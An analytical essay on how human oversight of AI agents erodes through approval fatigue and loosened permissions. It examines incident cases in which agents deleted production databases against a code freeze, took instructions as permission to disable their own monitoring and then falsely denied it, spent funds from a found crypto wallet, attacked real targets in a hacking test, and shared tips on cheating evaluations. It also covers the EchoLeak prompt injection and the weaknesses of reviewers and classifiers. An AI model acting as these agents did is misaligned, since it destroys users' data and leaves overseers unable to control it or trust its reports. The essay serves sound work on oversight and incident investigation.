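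### How an agent's limits loosen

The company in the invoice example might start by having a manager approve every payment the agent prepares. The first 1,000 payments go through without a problem. This is evidence that the agent is reliable, but it is weaker than it feels. If 0.3% of payments were faulty, a clean run of 1,000 would still happen about one time in twenty. At 20,000 payments a year, that rate would mean 60 faulty ones.

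Finance then lets payments under $2,000 go through without approval, because checking small sums by hand is a poor use of a manager's time. This makes the agent's record harder to interpret, since a faulty payment that nobody examines may never be counted as a fault. The agent can therefore look more reliable because fewer payments are checked.

A few months later, staff are tired of correcting suppliers' bank details for the agent, so IT gives it permission to edit them. IT believes a manager still looks at every payment. Finally, customer service hears how well the agent has done and starts using it for refunds, although its good record comes from paying known suppliers.

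The agent can now change a bank account number and send $1,900 to the new account without anyone checking, though nobody approved this combination. Finance stopped reviewing small payments before the agent could edit accounts, and IT later allowed the editing, believing that someone reviewed the payments. In authorization drift, a limit weakens within a single task as agents pass it on, whereas here the change takes months and a person approves each step.

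Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who describes the same gradual loosening among companies that sell and use AI. They let a model's output trigger consequential actions, usually with good results, and then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger's main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Past success is an especially poor guide to this risk. Wear on a screw builds up gradually even if nobody checks it, but an agent may have worked safely only because no attacker has tried yet.

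### What people do with permission requests

The best measurements of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

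Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they can be critical. But they may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the two rates are hard to compare.

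Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

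These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Still, the result fits with what Hossain and colleagues found when half of all requests were unsafe: volunteers shown a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The tasks were different, but people probably catch a much smaller share of unsafe requests when such requests are rare, as they are in ordinary work.

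Users also loosen the limits themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that new users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. According to the study, part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it, since it required manual approval by default. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

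Permanent rules are more worrying because they stay in force after the user has stopped paying attention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed nearly as much in practice. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

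Weaker evidence suggests that whole organizations are doing the same. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a JumpCloud survey in which the share of organizations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. JumpCloud, which sells software for managing company IT, has an interest in selling controls, and such a large change in that time could partly reflect who answered the survey.

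Anthropic responded to its own numbers by reducing how often Claude Code asks users for approval. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode an AI classifier checks each action and blocks the ones it judges risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode finish about 25% more code changes.

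Anthropic removed human approval and gained productivity, as companies often do in cases of drift, but it first measured what the old check caught. Alaska Airlines never did this with its grease. On this evidence, the new check is much stronger. However, Anthropic set out to match "an average user clicking through prompts", a standard that had already slipped. It was also arguing for its own product, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

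### Why a second reviewer may add little

A common response to a weak review is to add another one. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But reviewers often miss things for the same reason, for instance because they read the same incomplete summary. If 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, the share of problems that gets past both is

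0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%.

The first term covers shared misses, which no reviewer catches. The second covers problems that both reviewers happen to miss separately. Reliability engineers use the same sum for backup equipment.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 3.5% |
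| Three | 0.1% | 3.0% |

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and 30% of those misses have a cause common to all reviewers, adding a third reviewer to two barely helps, and no number of reviewers can bring the share of errors that get through below 3%. Reducing the shared causes helps more. If only 10% of misses had a shared cause, two reviewers would let through 1.8% of errors, fewer than three reviewers do when 30% of misses are shared.

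Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check against real data because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of those, so a classifier and a person together would have missed 110. The combined result is poor mainly because the testers caught so few commands overall. But they refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it let through, which hints that some commands are hard for both to catch, though six cases are too few to be sure.

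In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology laboratory they observed testing AI agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. Any number of reviewers could have checked the answer and missed the problem. The team discovered the shortcut only by looking at how the agent had reached its result.

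Adding a reviewer who examines different evidence is therefore more useful than adding another who examines the same evidence. But reviewers have a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. People who have to read that much for every simple question will soon stop reading the logs.

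Passi and Singh argue that intervening in an agent's work depends on knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing what it is doing, and having real control over it. In the systems they observed, developers put most of their effort into buttons for intervening and much less into helping people understand and observe the agent. They also warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and the remaining failures are harder to notice. Making an agent more reliable can therefore weaken human review of its work, although total harm may still fall if the agent improves faster than the reviewers get worse.

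Extra reviewers can also weaken each other. If one of two reviewers stops paying attention, nothing visibly goes wrong as long as the other stays alert, as with Rasmussen's layered safeguards. Even if both do good work, each may check a different part. Singh observes that adding reviewers to a large group of agents does not help unless somebody combines their findings into a judgment about the whole, since a discovery in one task can shape what agents do in another.

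### When the agents pick up loose habits

Drift in an organization can also reach its agents through their instructions, messages from other agents and their own notes from earlier work. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such surroundings matter. The researchers ran six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 210 office-style tasks under 16 sets of conditions. They kept the task the same but varied the supervisor's behavior, what fellow agents treated as normal, and the contents of the agent's long-term memory. Each could be protective, neutral or adverse.

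With no adverse condition, agents disclosed information without authorization in 16.5% of the cases where that could happen. The rate rose to 60.1% with two adverse conditions, then fell to 50.3% with all three. Five of the six models showed this decline. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third adverse condition may add little new pressure and introduce conflicting cues, but they did not test this explanation.

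Good influences did not reliably cancel out bad ones. When the supervisor was adverse, adding protective fellow agents cut unauthorized disclosure by only 6.3 percentage points. When the memory was adverse, adding a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues raised the rate of unsafe outcomes in all six models, by 14.5 points overall. Nobody has explained that result, but it suggests that a company which corrects its instructions after an incident should also check what its agents have stored in memory.

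In Workerville's adverse conditions, a supervisor might openly ask the agent to disclose restricted material or act before getting approval, which is plainly an error by the supervisor. The agent's memory might contain resentment, conspiracy theories, and precedents for acting before approval. Workerville also imposed each condition all at once. It shows that agents' behavior depends heavily on their surroundings, but it leaves open whether ordinary, gradual loosening would have a similar effect.

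### What could be measured before an accident

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's and Dekker's ideas to the companies that develop AI. They identify four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters:

- pressure to produce
- false assurance from past success
- a division of labor that keeps safety information from the people who decide
- outside oversight that loses its independence

They see all four in AI companies, which compete hard, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety teams from product teams, and largely write and enforce their own safety policies. Singh similarly uses Vaughan to explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7.

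One objection is that anyone can find drift after an accident, because almost every organization changes its rules and the changes that led toward the accident stand out afterward. *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a blog post about a study of the 2010 Pike River mine disaster, criticizes the study for accepting Dekker's idea without question and making the event fit it. Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They chose their historical cases because the records were so thorough, and say that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. An airline that stretched its maintenance intervals and never had a crash would not appear in such a study. They also accept that what they see in AI companies fits drift and organizational learning equally well.

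The objection is strong when drift is used to judge a past accident, but weaker when drift is something to watch for, because much of it shows up in recorded numbers. In 1996, anyone at Alaska Airlines could have plotted the lubrication interval and seen that the limit was moving, though not where the danger began. To know that, the airline needed measurements of wear in the thread. Technicians took them, but nobody required them to record or track the results, and the manufacturer had not asked to see them.

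A company that runs agents needs to measure the same two things. The first is how far it has moved from its original limits, such as the share of actions that nobody reviews, the number of standing permissions, and the uses that the original approval did not cover. Much of this can come from logs. The second is how much protection remains, which the company can measure by planting a few harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers catch. If the limits loosen and the catch rate stays the same, the company may have learned which checks it could do without. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the company has evidence of weakening review before anyone is harmed.

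Incident reports are a poor way to detect loosening limits, because people report departures from the current rule. Dekker notes that before 1985 a wear check missed at 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the official schedule allowed far longer. Similarly, an agent's unreviewed payment of $1,900 stops being a breach once the review threshold rises above that amount, and the change doesn't appear in the reports.

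Barkett and colleagues propose coding successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and comparing the changes with outside events. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, but follow competitors' releases and become more permissive over time if it is normalizing risk. The test could fail to find drift, which makes it fairer than an explanation constructed after an accident. A deployer could apply it to its own agents by recording what new evidence justified each permission it widened. A lack of known problems would be weak evidence unless someone had been looking for them.

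Measuring drift does not stop it unless someone acts on the result. Rasmussen advised making the boundaries of safe work visible and letting people practice near them, because wider safety margins tend to get used up under pressure. Barkett and colleagues would also restore the burden of proof NASA once used, so that an AI system is released more widely only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. For permissions, the simplest equivalent is an expiry date. The agent's right to edit bank details would lapse after six months unless someone reviewed what else the agent could do by then and renewed it.

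A manager who loosens a limit once, with a good record and no list of earlier changes, may have acted reasonably. Approving a sixth extension because it is only slightly longer than the fifth is much harder to defend if the company keeps such a list and the manager is responsible for reading it. If the company kept no list, a reviewer should ask who decided not to keep one, and whether a competent peer would have done the same.

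## Other incidents and red-team tests, put to the same questions

The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, but one case is little evidence of how often a claim that nobody erred is true. Seven other cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison using the same four questions. Less evidence has been published about them, and most involved at least one decision that is hard to defend.

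### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. Although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, it deleted the live database. The agent then told him that a rollback to an earlier state would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

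The agent broke an explicit instruction, but nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. According to Tom's Hardware, the company responded by starting to separate development databases, which people use for building and testing, from production databases, which hold live data.

Leaving the development and live databases joined looks like a plain error by Replit, and not only in hindsight. Professional software teams had long kept the two apart so that experiments couldn't damage live data. Replit also had more reason than most companies to separate them for its customers, since many of them are not programmers and would not know to ask. Separation would probably have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

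The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is closer to the invoice example. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* an agent that was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used a Railway access token it had found in an unrelated file.

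The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the backups in the same volume. The newest other backup PocketOS could use was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

| Decision | Purpose | What it also made possible |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS kept a Railway token in a file | Adding and removing web domains | Deleting production data |
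| Railway's programming interface carried out any authenticated request at once | Letting automated scripts run | Deleting a volume without confirmation or delay |
| Railway kept volume backups in the volume itself | Restoring earlier versions | Losing data and backups together |
| Cursor and PocketOS gave the agent written rules against destructive actions | Restraining the agent | An agent that ignored the rules could still act |

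Abdelwahab's reply on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway recovered the database and has added the delay to that route. A delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse, and a token that could only manage domains would have prevented it.

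Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab lists can be limited to a workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation, except under a separate scheme for outside applications. If the domains belonged to live services, a token restricted to the live environment could still have deleted the live database. Whoever created the token expected it to manage domains, and probably acted reasonably.

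Two other decisions are harder to defend. Railway had already concluded that deletions should be reversible, but left one official route on which they were permanent. PocketOS relied on backups stored in the same volume as its data, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane complains that this warning was buried, and a small company can't read every supplier's manual in full. But keeping a recent copy elsewhere is basic practice for a company whose customers can't operate without its data.

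Nobody was in a good position to see how the decisions combined, because PocketOS didn't know what its token could do and Railway didn't know that the token was in a file an agent could read. The loss did come from an interaction between decisions, but that doesn't make all of them reasonable.

### An outage that Amazon called user error

In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working in.

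Amazon rejected this account, attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or with manual work.

The user in this case was an Amazon engineer using Amazon's tool on Amazon's systems, so calling the incident user error moves the fault from a product to an employee within the same company. It may also blame the wrong employee. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that the engineer didn't know how much the role allowed. If someone else had set up the role, the engineer wasn't the one who made the error.

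Amazon is right that a person with too many permissions can also break things, but according to the newspaper, the agent chose the destructive step in this case. Amazon's explanation and its critics' explanation are compatible, because the broad role and the agent's choice may both have been necessary for the incident.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved in the December incident would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not. Treating an agent as an extension of its operator makes sense if it only carries out steps the operator has picked, but less sense if it picks the steps itself. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production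 systems.

The Decoder reports that a senior employee called two such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". That would be stronger evidence if the employee had said it before the outages. Still, Amazon itself describes an error, so the open question is who made it.

### Changes that looked good separately

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. GPT-4o was a chatbot rather than an agent, but the update is a good example of several changes combining badly. OpenAI explained in a May 2 postmortem that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have produced the flattery.

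Unlike in the invoice example, where nobody looked at the finished workflow, OpenAI had people look at the finished model. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the company's internal experts spend time with each new model before launch to catch problems that other tests miss. Some of them raised concerns about this update, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

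In its postmortem, OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision. It had trusted good test results over a few testers' unease, although the testers' job was to notice what the other tests missed. Overruling them because the other tests looked good defeated the purpose of asking them, and that was true before anyone knew how the release would turn out. Still, an admission made after a bad outcome can be too harsh, since many managers would have made the same choice. The flattery came from an interaction between changes, but OpenAI could have decided against the release based on what it knew at the time.

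### When agents decide that they have permission

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine programming work weakened the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

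In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, a workplace chat service, while searching it for employee feedback. Zorz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent at first decided this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and applied the rule to the alerts.

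In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told the first never to disable the monitor. When the first agent handed the work to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both it and the subagent treated the new wording as permission to disable the monitor. The user later asked directly whether the monitor was gone, and the agent falsely said it wasn't. This is the kind of authorization drift that Xu and colleagues measured in invented office tasks, except that the limit came from another agent, not the user.

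On this evidence, the two people who gave the instructions did nothing wrong. Almost any competent colleague would have told an agent to follow a reference program, or not to post messages while searching. It is less clear whether OpenAI erred in letting its agents change the monitoring of work they launched. Its automatic reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but evidently did not stop these. The cases are therefore mainly component failures, because a check did not work and the consequence is easy to follow.

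OpenAI also acknowledged several other cases in which agents started new work with monitoring off. If responsible staff knew of these cases before October and left the gap open, they probably erred, especially after what happened in July. OpenAI has not said when it learned of them. It says the behavior may be a "benign" excess of persistence and that it has no satisfying explanation.

Agents have also inferred permission when nobody had given an instruction. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that, during a June test, paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not provided. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public and that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the Hugging Face attack, an agent took another agent's "GO" as permission. In each case, a person who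 had granted only limited authority could not have known that the agent would infer more from another source.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied unclear authority more directly. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory environment, and some of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents had lasting memory, email and chat accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Each had an owner, but other people could also send it messages. The paper describes eleven cases, and in several the central question is whose instructions an agent should follow.

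In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret sent by email, and then to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its local email setup. This disabled the owner's email arrangement but left the secret on the email provider's server. In another case, a researcher used the owner's display name in a new chat, and the agent obeyed the researcher.

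An owner who gives an agent an email account has approved its use of email, and a stranger who asks for a favor has made a request the agent could refuse. Neither has approved destroying the mailbox. But the researchers built the environment to find such failures, so *Agents of Chaos* can't establish how often they happen at work. It also provides little evidence of what a competent employer would have done, since there was no employer with procedures, job descriptions or a history of earlier warnings. The paper is useful for identifying mechanisms, but because of these limits it isn't among the seven cases here.

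### A breach that took months to report

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events partly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a different government body, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

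The documents describe the response in much more detail than the decisions that led to the breach. Someone at OpenAI gave a research task and a connection to the live internet to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI has since blocked internet access during training and evaluation, but this does not show that the earlier choice was unreasonable. Nobody has published who made that choice, or whether they had heard about the agents that got onto the internet in May. There is too little evidence to judge whether a competent peer would have done the same.

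OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. Missing one break-in among that many runs may be understandable, although a monitor might have caught it at the time. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Its reasons are not public, but a month's delay is hard to justify once a company knows that its agent has broken into a government server.

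OpenAI sent its message at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 to an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency's security staff found it 35 and a half hours later, at 2:12 p.m. the next day, during what the agency calls a daily sweep. Either nobody did the sweep on the first day or whoever did it overlooked the message. The staff then investigated the flaw and confirmed on September 15 that it was real. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

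Apart from the first day, the agency's steps were fairly ordinary. An inbox for tips receives many reports of possible flaws, and checking a report before alarming ministers is sensible. But OpenAI's own agent had already used this flaw, so OpenAI was not in the position of an outside researcher who had only noticed one. The email disclosed this, but described it generally as a "security vulnerability". By reporting a completed break-in through a channel for potential problems, OpenAI made it more likely that competent staff would respond too slowly.

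### A hacking test with access to real targets

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking tests intended for a simulated network. The agents had access to the internet, and the models' usual safeguards against hacking were off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

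OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. In one test, it used a credential that another lab's agent had left where anyone could find it. Neither developer had intended the models to work together.

Turning off the safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, as it did at OpenAI, and many realistic tasks need the internet. But nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use it, which the institute identifies as a possible contributing cause. That omission is hard to defend, because a tester who connects a hacking agent to real computers would normally tell it which ones are off limits. It is still unclear what the staff thought the agents had been told, or which other controls they were relying on.

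The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions, which organizations can rarely do with a human accident. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. When asked separately, the model often described attacking as harmful. So a mistaken belief that the target was part of the exercise does not explain the attacks, and correcting it would probably not have prevented them.

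The replays do not show whether explicit rules on internet use would have worked, because telling a model that a target is real is different from telling it to leave the target alone. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer, better at recognizing tests, or both.

Replays are a good way to find out what a model would have done, but they reveal much less about the organization. Researchers can run the same agent a thousand times with one sentence changed, but the staff who met and agreed to leave internet access on can't make that decision again without knowing what happened. Only records from before the test could establish what the staff knew and whether anyone raised a concern.

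### How the seven cases compare

The table sorts the cases by what seems to have contributed most. "Interaction" means that the combination of decisions or changes mattered more than any one of them, even if one was an error.

| Case | Did anyone break a rule? | Would a competent peer have done the same? | Would one different decision have prevented it? | Had anyone the task of looking at the combination? | Type |
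|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | The agent | No, on keeping the databases joined | Probably, by separating them | Unknown | Plain error |
| AWS outage | Unclear | Doubtful | Probably, with a narrower role | Unknown | Plain error |
| PocketOS deletion | The agent | Yes on the token, doubtful on backups and undo | Yes, in several ways | Apparently not | Interaction |
| GPT-4o update | None reported | Doubtful | Yes, by delaying the release | Yes, the expert testers | Interaction, then plain error |
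| Medicare breach | The agent | Unknown | Yes, by withholding internet access | Unknown | Too little evidence |
| OpenAI's October cases | The agents | Yes on the instructions, unknown on the gap | Probably, if the reviewer had blocked the changes | Unknown | Component failure |
| UK institute's test | Unclear | Doubtful on the missing rules | Yes, by keeping the agents offline | Unknown | Interaction |

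None of the seven cases supports the claim that nobody erred anywhere in the deployment. Replit, AWS, PocketOS and GPT-4o count against it. The other three remain open because information about the most important decisions is missing. The Hugging Face breach also counts against the claim, making five of eight cases.

The cases give much stronger support to a narrower claim, that somebody close to the harm acted reasonably in several of them. The person who created PocketOS's token, the two OpenAI employees who gave routine instructions, and most of the Australian officials who handled the email all seem to have done what competent peers would have done. Blaming any of them would have been unfair and would not have fixed the cause. People further from the harm made most of the doubtful decisions when they designed a service, set a permission or approved a release.

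No case appears as drift, but that is probably because most of the accounts begin only a few days before the harm. Alaska Airlines' maintenance records covered three decades, and without that history the last lubrication interval would have looked like an isolated bad decision. The AWS outage is the most likely candidate for drift. Engineers may have gradually come to trust Kiro with changes that once needed a second person, but nobody has published when or why the practice changed.

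These counts also can't be used to estimate a rate. The cases became public because the harm was visible, somebody complained, or a company chose to disclose them. An invoice paid to a supplier with a lapsed contract would be unlikely to make the news. If accidents in which no one erred tend to be small and internal, a collection like this one will miss most of them.

### Who writes the accounts

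Most of the evidence comes from organizations with a stake in how the failure is explained. A company that sells the tool benefits from calling the failure "user error". A customer who gave the tool too much access benefits from blaming a "rogue agent", and a developer can too, because the phrase draws attention to the model and away from the staff who tested it. Each phrase attributes the failure to one part of the deployment, usually one for which the speaker is not responsible.

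Accounts of the Replit deletion differ on who was to blame. Lemkin's posts described Replit as going "rogue", while The Stack's headline attributed the deletion to the chief executive using the tool. In the PocketOS case, Crane blames Cursor and Railway and had already contacted lawyers. Railway's reply is titled as though the customer's AI were the problem, and it recommends Railway's own products. But Abdelwahab concedes in it that Railway's interface lacked a delay and that its flow steered people toward powerful tokens. This concession deserves more weight than the rest of the article because it runs against the writer's interest. The UK institute's statement that its own instructions may have contributed deserves more weight for the same reason.

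Accounts also depend on when they were written. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS believed it had lost three months of data. Railway later recovered the database. Lemkin's agent also told him at first that the data could not be recovered. Readers who saw only the early accounts would greatly overestimate the harm, which invites outcome bias.

The agents' own explanations are poor evidence. Replit's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage 95 out of 100. The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. A language model asked to explain a disaster will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what caused the behavior. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback, and one of OpenAI's agents denied something it had done. Where logs can establish what happened, investigators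 should rely on them rather than on what an agent confesses or denies.

OpenAI now publishes more about its agents' misconduct than most companies do. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026 with six reports, sets out a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected behavior. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page covered 19 incidents. Forlini notes that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The reports are valuable, but OpenAI decides what goes into them, and they focus mostly on how the model behaved.

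In early September, it became public that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. But, as Fortune (2026) points out, the company did not say in its statement what it had known or when it had learned of the attack. Without those two facts, outsiders cannot judge whether its staff acted reasonably.

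Independent collections have a similar limit for a different reason. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that an evaluation group maintains, scores each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to hide this. Both scores describe the agent, so they don't show who had given it access, what that person had been told, or whether a colleague had objected.

The changes an organization makes after an incident can be more informative than its account of the cause. Amazon blamed a user and then required a second person's approval. Railway wrote about the customer's AI and then added a delay to its own interface. These changes show which controls were missing. They do not prove that leaving them out was an error, because a sensible organization will also fix a gap that nobody could reasonably have noticed before.

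## What the records have to show

For several of the decisions described so far, outsiders cannot say whether a competent peer would have done the same, because nobody has published what the people involved knew at the time. Explanations written after the harm are a poor substitute, since their writers know the outcome and often have interests to protect. Records that people and software made before anyone knew there would be an incident are better evidence.

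The most obvious record is a list of the agent's actions. For the invoice that reached the wrong approver, the list has five lines: subtract tax, subtract the discount, send to the manager, approve, pay. Every step was authorized, so the list shows a reviewer nothing irregular. To judge the approvals, the reviewer has to know who authorized each step, for how long, what information that person relied on, and what they were not shown.

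Nobody can list everything they haven't seen, so for the last item a company can save the exact screen or document on which someone based a decision. A reviewer can later compare it with what the company's systems held at that moment. If the manager's screen showed $9,900 while the database still held the original $11,000, the reviewer can find the discrepancy without relying on the manager's memory.

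### Records of what the agent did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the information investigators need about an agent into three kinds. It also separates what belongs in every incident report from more sensitive material, which developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Kind of information | In every incident report | Kept for investigators |
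|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions, basic settings and links to public documentation | Training and evaluation documents, change logs, and a secure way to rerun the system |
| Information about tools | Each tool's version, what it lets the agent do and what access it requires | How the agent got access, what it tried, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

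Activity logs have to cover every component of an agent, including those outside the model. In the invoice workflow, a log of the model alone might contain none of the arithmetic. The logs should also include the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

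Change logs would show when each of the two invoice components went live. Access to the system would let investigators replay the incident, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its hacking test. Information about tools would matter most in the PocketOS case, where the agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. Users hold some of this information, such as which accounts they connected to the agent, so developers may have to ask them for it.

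Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate what can't be learned without such records. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

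The items in the table describe the agent and its equipment, so an investigator could have all of them and still not know why OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the June evaluation run.

### Records of what people decided

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) want organizations to preserve organizational context too, including design changes made after release, assumptions about risk, oversight structures, and the routes for approval and escalation. Such documents describe how decisions were supposed to happen. To judge partial approvals, a reviewer also needs a record of the decisions people made, including those that are easy to lose because nothing visible happens at the time.

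A decision to continue after a warning is one of the things the records have to show. One sentence written on June 27 could have settled much of what outsiders still don't know about the on-call staff's advice. An entry such as "The evaluation team confirmed that it expects this traffic" would have done much to justify the advice, while "Evaluation team not asked" would have shown that it was weak.

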